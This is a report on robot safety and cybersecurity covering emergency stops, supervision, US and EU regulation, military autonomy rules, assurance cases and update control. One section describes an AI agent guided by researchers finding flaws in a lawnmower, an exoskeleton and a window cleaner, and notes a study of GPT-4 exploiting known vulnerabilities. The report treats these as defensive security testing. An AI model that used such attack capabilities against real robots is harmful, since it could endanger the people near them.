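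Cutting the power is a suitable way to stop a tracked robot on level ground, but not a legged one. A separate stop needs its own hardware and regular tests, and someone has to carry the remote control. A button on the robot needs no radio link, but a person must approach a machine that may be dangerous to press it.

### Drills

Even a person whose only job is to stop a robot may hesitate. In the dance workshops in *Somatic Safety*, the team member at the emergency stop did not want to spoil the session, and after pressing the button she was unsure whether she had pressed it properly. Drills could teach staff what a successful stop feels like and give managers a chance to make clear that nobody will be blamed for an unnecessary one.

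Even the most experienced student pilots suspected the wrong cause at first, so drills should include faults whose cause is unclear. In interviews for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, hospital nurses stressed that robots should work under human supervision. The study recommends procedures for working without the robots and clear requirements for staff skills.

There is little direct evidence that drills reduce injuries from robots. Drills also take staff time away from patients. Two 20-minute drills a year for 300 staff would use 200 working hours. Adding a robot to a hospital's existing fire drills may be more practical.

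### Fewer robots per person

The Duke operators supervised three drones in one mission and six in the other. With six, their drones took about three times as much damage from flying through hazardous areas, but the operators were not significantly worse at judging whether a drone was under attack. Having fewer drones seems to have given them more time to prevent harm without improving their judgement once a warning had shown them where to look.

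Finding the faulty robot without a warning may be harder. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), people watched a simulated drone swarm in which one drone had failed. In one scenario, 51% identified the failed drone's group, but only 11% identified the drone itself. Participants still rated the task as fairly easy, which suggests that supervisors may not realise they need help. The researchers did not test a smaller swarm, so this result is only indirect evidence for limiting the number of robots.

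Halving the number of robots each person watches doubles the hours of supervision, which may remove much of the reason for buying robots. A cheaper option would be to have fewer robots moving at once during night shifts, when the fewest people are available to respond.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt avoids most of the delay of waiting for a person to step in. In tests for *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, researchers interrupted a humanoid's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is promising, but after only 12 successful trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four. The researchers had not yet measured how often the robot would stop unnecessarily or how far it would travel while stopping.

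The coffee robot did not follow the rule against automatic restart. It paused when its camera detected a hand in its workspace and resumed as soon as the hand was gone. This is convenient for making coffee but too risky for a stronger robot.

An automatic halt is probably the best of these remedies for a slow, wheeled delivery robot, because an occasional unnecessary stop does little harm. It is less suitable for tasks such as lifting a patient, where a supervisor has to finish or reverse the movement, which is much harder than stopping it.

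*Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI model called Astra as the supervisor of a robot handling objects. With Astra's help, the robot completed 37 of the 85 tasks it had failed alone, but it also failed 11 that it had previously completed. Astra had intervened in all 11, and in three of them its corrective grasp missed the object. The takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again.

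## What the law requires of makers and operators

A robot's intended use largely determines whether its maker has to build in an independent stop or an automatic halt. The same mechanical arm could be a medical device in an operating theatre, machinery in a hospital kitchen and part of a weapon on a military vehicle. The United States regulates medical robots closely but has no general security law for connected products. European Union law covers more kinds of robot, but many of its new duties start between January 2027 and August 2030. Armed forces mostly write their own rules.

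### Medical robots in the United States

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates medical devices. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, a company seeking the FDA's permission to sell one has had to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
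- keep the device and related systems secure, with regular updates for known flaws and faster ones for critical flaws;
- list the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

The list of software components is useful when researchers find a flaw in shared software such as ROS, because the maker can quickly check which of its robots contain it. The law, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, also covers "related systems". This matters because all five TUG flaws were in a server, so a rule that covered only the robot would have missed them.

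According to Sobande (2025), the FDA interprets the definition of a cyber device to include any device that contains software or is itself software. So a maker probably can't avoid these duties by telling hospitals to keep a robot offline.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what evidence makers should submit. It made only a small change to the June 2025 version it replaced. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency updated the references to match its new quality rules. The recommendations are not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). A maker may offer other evidence but must still meet the duties in section 524B.

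The government can also punish poor security under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain public money through false claims. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the act with section 524B. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws.

Section 524B does not cover robots that the FDA cleared before March 2023, unless the maker changes one enough to need new permission. Robots last long enough that some hospitals may still use these older models well into the 2030s.

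A robot counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. This includes surgical robots and, usually, powered patient lifts, but not a cart that only carries linen and medicines. Whether a telepresence robot counts depends on its intended use. In 2013 the FDA cleared one called the RP-VITA for monitoring hospital patients, whereas a temi robot sold for family calls would normally need no clearance. The makers of two robots with similar cameras and motors can therefore have very different security duties, even if both robots are used on the same ward.

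### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the 2006 machinery law on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks call for it. Under these rules, a maker would struggle to defend a safety controller with a default login, like the one SICK made.

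The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record any changes to it. For five years after each upload of safety software, the maker must make it possible to keep a log of the version and related interventions. These logs could help investigators distinguish an intrusion from a malfunction, but the regulation reserves them for national authorities checking whether the machine complies. It doesn't give an injured resident or a care home a right to see them.

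Several of the regulation's rules on stopping and control would have helped in earlier cases. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A lost wireless connection must not cause danger. Using one control station must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. This last rule would prohibit the hidden second session on the Vision 60 if the regulation covered that robot.

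The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data on those decisions and keep that data for a year.

An independent assessor (a notified body) must check machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. A learning camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a person's hand would need this check. A language model that chooses which object the robot picks up probably would not, although picking up a pan of hot oil could hurt someone. The maker would still have to assess that risk, but could do so itself.

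An operator that makes a "substantial modification" to a robot after its sale can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. A care home that bolted a powerful arm to a delivery robot might meet this test. A manufacturer's planned update would not, even if it greatly changed the robot's behaviour.

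The regulation excludes weapons, seagoing vessels, many household appliances, and machinery specially designed for military, police or temporary laboratory use. The police exclusion depends on how a robot was designed, not who buys it, so the Vision 60 may well be excluded, but a Go2 that a police force buys off the shelf is probably still covered. A companion robot sold for private homes may count as a household appliance, but the same model is harder to classify when it is used in a care home.

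### Security updates and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) sets out the CRA's duties article by article. Makers must assess the risks, sell only products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, list software components, test regularly and fix flaws without delay. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027.

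Security support must normally last at least five years. It must also reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, so a company would find it difficult to justify only five years of support for a robot expected to last ten.

Reporting has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. When a maker learns that an attacker is using a flaw in its product, it must:

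1. send an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

Makers must also give a first warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours. Criminals broke into Energize Lab's server in March 2026. If that happened today, and they could have used the server to plant malicious code in the company's toys, Energize Lab would probably have to report it.

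A flaw that only researchers have used would not normally trigger a report, so the duty would not have applied to McAfee's test on the temi or Laflamme's on the Unitree G1. This limit keeps authorities from receiving a report on every bug, but they may first hear of a dangerous flaw after an attack. According to the European Commission, the security teams that receive reports can delay sharing them with other countries, for example if the information is too sensitive or the reporting platform is compromised.

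Until the CRA fully applies, many robots with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth must meet security rules for radio equipment. Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices* gives the rules' start date as 1 August 2025 and lists baby monitors among the products covered. The rules are meant to protect networks and personal data and to prevent fraud, but they do not require makers to provide continuing support or report attacks, as the CRA does. The European Commission will repeal them on the day the CRA fully applies.

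The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) excludes medical devices, which have their own EU law, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells robot security, objects that the CRA requires only one check of a product unless somebody substantially modifies it.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and security. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as some in employment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most robots that qualify as high-risk would fall in the later group.

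The amendment also removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This spares makers from following two overlapping laws, but it is not yet clear how closely the new requirements will match those in the AI Act. Toys and medical devices remain directly under the AI Act.

AI in a medical device or toy counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The amended definition of a safety component excludes functions that only add convenience or improve performance, but it still includes components whose failure endangers people. A maker therefore could not avoid the rules just by calling a robot's planning software a convenience feature.

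A company that sells one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. The exemption spares makers from recertifying a finished product, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design unchanged. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

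### Toys and mental health

The EU's new toy law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, will apply from 1 August 2030. It covers products intended for play by children under 14, even if play is not their only purpose. Makers of digital toys will have to consider risks to mental health as well as physical injury. This requirement improves on the ISO/IEC child-safety guide and could apply to a robot that shakes when a child wants to stop playing.

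The CRA will cover toy security sooner. It treats connected toys that talk, film or track a child's location as "important" products. An outside body must assess these toys unless their makers fully follow recognised EU standards. Such an assessment should have revealed that the robot Kaspersky examined did not check callers.

US law requires independent testing of toys for physical hazards such as small parts. A separate privacy law requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect children's personal data. Neither law requires a general test of who can call a child through a robot.

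### Standards for service robots and humanoids

Laws often set a goal and leave the engineering details to standards. Under EU law, if a maker follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist people, and machines that carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices, military robots and anything faster than 20 km/h. It mainly addresses physical dangers, such as collisions and falls, so a robot could meet the standard and still accept commands from a stranger. Work on a revised edition has widened its scope to service robots in general.

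Humanoids fit existing standards poorly because many fall over when their power is cut. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. That scope would exclude robots in a nursing home or a martial arts show, where the people nearby have no training.

In 2025, China issued GB/T 45502, a national standard on information security for service robots. The prefix "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, so it does not by itself oblige makers to comply, but buyers can require compliance in their contracts.

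Standards can also conflict with the law. According to the European Commission's minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected to the draft revision of ISO 12100, the machine design standard discussed after the chess accident. The draft would allow other protection where guards are impractical, but France argued that the Machinery Regulation requires physical barriers. The group agreed that the draft needed to change. The draft's more flexible approach may be more practical for a chess robot, which has to share a board with its opponent.

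### Human judgement over weapons

The main US rule for armed robots is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not always require a person to approve each shot. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate such weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

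Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must reduce the chance of an unintended attack and of an outsider taking control. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact, it must not choose a new target by itself. Controls must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. On an armed robot, a hidden second session like the one on the Vision 60 would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

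Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds from this review, including supervised systems that defend fixed sites against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot fits that description fairly well, so the exemption covers the situation in which Patriot crews found supervision hardest. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

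After a change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. This rule is broader than the EU's test for machinery because it covers changes in the enemy as well as in the machine.

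The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a Vision 60 that carries only cameras. Skyborne's armed version is covered, but it would probably not need the senior review if an operator selects every target.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development. A larger revision may be coming. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

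Other US documents point towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine partly describes future systems. But AI that starts actions could leave more people, like the Patriot crews, with very little time to object.

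The United Kingdom's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this allows the amount of human control to vary with the situation. JSP 936, a set of rules from 2024, makes named senior people accountable for the safe and responsible use of AI in defence.

### Duties for five kinds of robot

The dates in this table show when future EU duties begin. For the companion and the child's robot, it gives only EU rules:

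| Robot | Applicable rule | Proof before sale | Update duty | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital delivery robot | EU: Machinery Regulation (January 2027) and CRA (December 2027). US: no specific security law | EU: usually the maker's own assessment. US: no FDA clearance if it only carries supplies | EU: security support from December 2027. US: no specific duty | EU: exploited flaws within 24 hours. US: mainly serious injuries to workers |
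| Surgical robot | US: medical device law, with section 524B for newer models. EU: Medical Device Regulation | US: usually FDA clearance or approval. EU: notified body | US: regular and urgent updates under section 524B. EU: continuing risk management | US: deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. EU: serious incidents within 15 days at most |
| Care-home companion | Radio-equipment rules now; CRA (December 2027); possibly the Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker's own assessment | Security support from December 2027 | Exploited flaws within 24 hours |
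| Child's robot | Current toy and radio-equipment rules; CRA (December 2027); new toy law (August 2030) | Maker's own assessment if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | Security support from December 2027 | Exploited flaws within 24 hours; serious accidents without undue delay |
| Military vehicle | US: Directive 3000.09 if armed. EU: civilian rules exclude specially designed military machines | US: military testing, plus senior review for some autonomous weapons | US: retesting after changes, but no public deadline for fixing flaws | Internal military reports, with no general duty to publish |

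### What makers say about cost and delay

European manufacturers have asked for more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's security requirements. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) points out that the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will apply less than 11 months after the regulation does. They fear having to change their products and paperwork twice, and complain that the necessary standards would arrive only in late 2026. They want the security requirements of both laws to apply from 11 December 2027.

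The manufacturers estimate the cost at more than €1 million per "platform architecture", a basic design that several products can share. Their figures add up to about €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays for six staff over two years. That is €133 per robot if spread over 10,000 robots, but €13,300 if spread over 100. The cost per robot would therefore be much higher for a small company making specialised care robots than for a large maker of lawnmowers.

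The request puts the extra cost of duplicated requirements at €5 million for some manufacturers. It calls 70% of these costs "generic and unavoidable", which suggests a delay would save at most the other €1.5 million. The figures are the members' own estimates. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the groups behind the request represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and material-handling machines, so the costs for care robots could be quite different.

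The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any delay. It argues that companies have known about the requirements for years, and those that did nothing would probably not use extra time well. Buyers would also find it hard to tell a protected machine from one sold under the older rules. ETUC goes too far in claiming that a remotely accessible machine must be free of vulnerabilities, since neither law demands perfect software. But it is right that the CRA does not fully replace the machinery rules, because a secure connection does not ensure that an emergency stop works.

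ETUC also rejects the argument that independent checks of AI have to wait for standards, because notified bodies can use current technical knowledge. In an earlier industry paper, the manufacturers asked to delay these checks by at least 24 months. They dropped this request in 2026 without giving a reason.

In April 2026 the European Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay to the machinery security rules "at present". It was prioritizing EN 50742, a standard on tampering, whose publication was planned for October. The July amendment to the AI Act left the rules' January 2027 start date unchanged.

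Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties partly because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Machine makers had made much the same argument. Treating the two cases differently may be defensible, because engineers already know how to check passwords and sign updates, while methods for testing a learning system are less settled. A brief delay to paperwork would do little harm, but the makers' argument does not justify selling new robots with a shared password in the meantime.

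### Gaps between the rules

Most of these laws regulate makers, although hospitals and care homes decide where robots work and who supervises them. EU law requires most larger hospitals to manage security risks and report significant incidents, but it may not cover care homes that mainly provide long-term care. In the United States, hospitals' main federal security duty is to protect patient data, so a hospital could meet it without having a plan for stopping a hijacked robot cart.

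Accident statistics also leave out many of the people most at risk. EU law requires the Commission to consider past injuries when deciding which machines need stricter checks. According to the April minutes, the Commission's current study concentrates on accidents at work. An attempt to add other accidents from the European Injury Database failed because the data were incompatible. The figures may therefore include a nurse hurt by a robot but omit a resident or visiting child hurt by the same robot.

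The same general-purpose humanoid can fall into different categories depending on where it is used. A G1 might be in a laboratory on Monday, a nursing home on Tuesday and a children's show on Saturday. The people who rent it out may not consider themselves responsible for its safety. Regulators could require the maker to list the settings it has assessed, and require anyone who uses the robot elsewhere to reassess it before the public comes near it.

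## Keeping safety evidence current as robots and attackers change

A safety approval covers one version of a robot, in one kind of place, against the attacks its assessors knew about. All three can change while the certificate stays the same. An update may give the robot a new ability. A hospital may move a delivery robot from a pharmacy corridor to a dementia ward, where people walk more slowly and may not understand what it is doing. Attackers may also learn something new, as they could when Makris published Unitree's shared keys in July 2025. Many more people could then break into the robots, although the robots themselves had not changed.

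### An AI agent tests three robots

AI has made it easier to look for security flaws. In *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested three robots using CAI, a free program that runs an AI agent for security work. The robots were a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner.

The agent received each robot's product name but no technical documents or earlier research. It worked out how the robot communicated, looked for weaknesses and tried to prove they were real. People guided it throughout and stepped in for safety reasons when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

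| Robot | Findings | Most serious physical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | An intruder could send commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone in Bluetooth range could send commands to the motors |
| Window cleaner | 17 | An intruder could turn off the suction while the robot was on a window |

The researchers rated 16 of the 38 findings critical, 14 high, 6 medium and 2 low. The total is slightly high because two exoskeleton flaws had no working attack, one window-cleaner finding appeared only once, the team inferred another from a chip's usual settings, and two more concerned privacy law. Excluding these six leaves 32 findings, which is still a lot for three products.

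The tests took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. This helps to confirm the flaws, but it makes the researchers' claim that such work used to take "months" look exaggerated. The researchers also conclude that anyone can now attack robots this way. They may be right, but security researchers guided the agent, so the study does not show how well a beginner would do.

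Most of the flaws were basic. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots in 2017, including missing logins and unsigned updates, and that the three newer robots had the same kinds of weakness. Their makers could probably have used the same tool to find many of these flaws before sale.

Hypershell refused to accept the researchers' report. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers because they think the CVE system does little to get flaws fixed. A buyer who checks only the CVE list would therefore not learn of these findings.

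Two companies linked to the study have a commercial interest in its subject. Alias Robotics, which developed CAI, sells robot security, and IOActive, which employs one co-author, sells security assessments. Some support comes from outside their industry. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Google's AI found a flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google has its own reasons to publicise this, and the flaw was not in a robot, but the report supports the broader claim that AI can find serious flaws in products already in use.

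### The argument against one-time certification

In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches argued that AI agents undermine the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act asks makers to follow a sound process, not to sell flawless products. According to Mayoral-Vilches, this works only if four assumptions hold:

1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. The flaws known on the day of sale are close to all those that someone could find soon afterwards.
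3. Attacks are rare enough to stand out.
4. Makers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can still work if the first assumption fails, because a maker with too many reports can fix the most dangerous flaws first and document why. If the other three fail, the certificate loses its meaning. A new AI tool could find a serious flaw in a robot a week after it passed every check, and this wouldn't trigger a new assessment because nobody had modified the robot.

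In a sample of 3,549 security flaws matched with attacks, the median time from a flaw's publication to an attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The sample includes only flaws for which an attack exists, so it does not show how often attackers use a typical robot flaw. Faster patching would have been too late for many of these flaws, because the attack existed by the day of publication.

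In a 2024 study, an AI agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known security flaws when it had their descriptions, but only 7% without them. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what AI agents can do now.

The argument is less convincing as a criticism of the whole law, because makers must keep testing their products and fixing flaws after the formal assessment. But Mayoral-Vilches is right that a two-year-old certificate is weak evidence that a care home's robot is secure today.

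The proposed remedy is continuous certification, in which an AI agent supervised by people would keep attacking the product to find new flaws and help fix them. A big advance in attackers' abilities could also trigger a new assessment. In tests of Alias Robotics' defensive product, an AI attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1 and from 75% to 8% on the Hookii mower. These results are promising, but they come from the company that makes the defensive product. The paper also wrongly attributes all 38 findings from the March study to the mower, which had only nine.

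Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defensive agent can itself be attacked. The agent could also make a mistake while changing the settings of a robot that is lifting someone. Makers could get much of the benefit more safely by having an agent attack a test robot before every release and at regular intervals afterwards.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be "this robot can safely carry supplies on these four wards". Smaller claims support it, for example that the robot stops before it hits someone. Each smaller claim depends on evidence, such as braking tests, and on assumptions, such as a dry floor and a load of no more than 340 kg.

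When something changes, an engineer can look for the assumptions that are no longer true and use these links to trace which claims have lost their support. A folder of test certificates does not show which claims depend on which assumptions.

Assurance cases can be biased because their writers usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed key dangers, in part because people had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Someone outside the project should therefore try to disprove each claim, and the case should include the results that count against it.

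### A delivery robot gets an arm

Suppose a hospital has delivery robots similar to the TUG, and the maker offers an update that adds an arm and the software to control it. The arm takes supplies out of the drawers and puts them on a counter, which saves nurses from unloading them. The old assurance case was for a slow cart that could not grip or open anything. At least five of its claims now fail:

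| Old claim | Why it fails | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Force: the robot can hurt people only by bumping or pinning them | The arm can hit or squeeze someone, or drop a load | Measure impact and grip forces at different speeds and loads |
| Reach: people are safe outside the robot's path | The arm extends beyond the cart | Test detection on all sides, including of seated patients and children; check that the robot does not tip over |
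| Medicines: only someone at the robot can take them | An intruder could use the arm to open a drawer or pass medicine to an accomplice | Attack the arm's controls and try to reach locked drawers |
| E-stop: the button makes the robot harmless | The arm may fall or keep a hand trapped | Press the button in many arm positions, with a load and with a dummy hand in the gripper |
| Staff training: staff know to step aside | They may still be within reach, and may have to free someone | Run a drill with a trapped dummy |

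The change in reach is larger than it may seem. If a robot has length *L* and width *W*, and its arm can extend a distance *r* beyond every edge, the floor area in which it can touch someone is

*LW* + 2*r*(*L* + *W*) + π*r*²

For a robot measuring 1.2 by 0.6 metres with an arm that extends 0.8 metres, this area grows nearly eightfold, from 0.7 to 5.6 square metres. Keeping the arm folded while the robot drives would solve much of the problem. A separate switch should confirm that the arm is folded, because the software that moves the arm could be wrong about its position.

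Some of the old evidence is still valid, such as tests showing that the robot rejects updates without a genuine digital signature. The braking tests need repeating because the arm adds weight. So do the obstacle tests, since the arm might block a sensor.

### Who approves the release and who can withdraw it

At the maker, the heads of safety and security should both have to approve the arm, because each may notice a danger that the other misses. The team that built it should not have the final say. At the hospital, one named manager should be responsible for the decision. The pharmacy should be able to refuse the arm access to medicines, and ward managers should be able to refuse the robot until their staff have trained with it. If the arm has a medical purpose, such as helping to lift patients, the maker will probably need a regulator's permission too.

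More people should be able to withdraw the arm than to approve it. Anyone nearby should be able to stop a single robot, and the manager on duty should disable the arms on the whole fleet if:

- an arm touches a person unexpectedly, even without injuring them;
- an emergency stop fails or leaves someone trapped;
- an arm moves without a matching command in the log;
- medicine that a robot could reach goes missing without explanation;
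- a robot has a software version that nobody approved;
- someone discloses a way to control the arm without a login, and there is no fix or reliable workaround.

The robots could keep making deliveries with their arms locked in the folded position, provided the maker has tested them that way. If the cause might be an intruder on the fleet server, locking the arms is not enough, and staff should take the robots out of service.

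### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a medical device maker can get permission in advance for some future changes to a device. The company describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews when deciding whether to allow the device on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal for AI software. Congress put it into law in 2022 for medical devices in general.

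The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, including the results they must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

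The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, explains how a maker uses the plan. The maker first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether the change followed the planned methods and met the planned targets. If the change passes both checks, the maker can release it and record it. If not, the normal rules apply, and the maker will usually need a new application.

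*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the old version in different groups of patients. Similar targets are harder to set for a robot, because no fixed dataset covers every position in which a person might stand, reach or fall.

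In the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on proposed rules for all types of device, officials asked makers to limit these plans to a few specific changes that they can test. Under the proposal, the device must keep its intended use. A change that affects an existing risk may qualify, but the proposal does not extend this to changes that create a new risk. The hospital robot's new arm would therefore be unlikely to qualify, even if the robot were a medical device. Support for a new operating system might qualify.

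Under the same proposal, fixes for recalls and safety problems generally do not qualify. This makes sense because a maker can't describe a defect it hasn't discovered, but it makes the plans least useful in an emergency.

Few companies use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not identify what was holding makers back, and they did not test whether devices with plans were safer.

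*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the act similarly lets a maker avoid a new assessment for changes it defined in the first one, but does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition could let a robot change a great deal without another check.

### Finding problems between approvals

Of the practices below, attack testing has the best evidence behind it. It has found flaws in the temi, the Unitree G1 and many other robots, and several makers then fixed the flaws. There is little direct evidence that the other practices reduce injuries, but earlier failures show why some of them are needed.

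The hospital and the maker should both keep a record of every robot's hardware, firmware, AI model, settings and latest test results. Some da Vinci consoles left the factory with outdated display firmware, so a maker cannot assume its robots run the newest version. Since an intruder could make a robot report the wrong version, technicians should sometimes check the installed version with a separate tool.

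Safety and security engineers should analyse dangers together. They could start with an event, such as a robot arm dropping a tray of hot food, and list its possible causes, including a worn brake, a software failure and a false command from an attacker. The security team might suggest cutting the robot's power when it detects an intruder, but the safety team would know that this could make the arm fall. The same approach might have revealed that a single forged packet could stop the Raven II surgical robot.

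Simulation lets makers repeat attack tests cheaply after each update. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool that applies attack scenarios to a maker's own simulated robot. VicOne based it partly on a hacking contest in which 16 teams produced 25 successful solutions. The contest shows that skilled people can change how robots behave, but not how well the simulator predicts attacks on real robots. A simulator can also miss worn cables, radio interference and delays. Makers should use simulation to search for dangerous cases, then repeat the worst ones on hardware.

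Another test is to break each safeguard on purpose and check whether anyone gets a warning. On the delivery robot, a technician could unplug the force sensor or disable the switch that detects a folded arm. The arm should then stay still, and the display should show the reason. As with Intuitive's test for bent screws, a missing result should count as a failure.

### Staged release and rollback

A hospital can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. At the rate of UCSF's TUGs, three robots would make about 1,430 trips in 30 days. If none caused an injury, the rule applied earlier to the da Vinci 5 would exclude only injury rates above about 1 in 480 trips. All 27 robots would make about 12,900 trips in the next 30 days, which could lower the limit to about 1 in 4,300 if again none caused an injury. These limits apply to malfunctions, but an uneventful month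 is very weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker may wait until the whole fleet has the update.

Monitoring should continue well after the first month. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, so the pattern may differ for robots.

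Rollback means returning to an earlier software version when an update causes trouble. It can reopen a security hole that the update had closed, so the robot should accept only older versions that the maker still considers safe. The older software may also not match the robot's current hardware. If technicians roll back the delivery robot's software but leave the arm attached, the robot will steer through doorways without accounting for the arm.

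### Recovery, shared warnings and old robots

A recovery drill tests whether a hospital can keep working during an attack and then restore its robots safely. Staff should deliver medicines by hand while technicians reinstall the software from a clean copy and change any passwords an intruder could have seen. The hospital should measure how long patients wait for medicines and check that every robot returns to service with the correct software version. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page links to a playbook for preparing for attacks on medical devices across a region, but there is little evidence on how well such drills work for robots.

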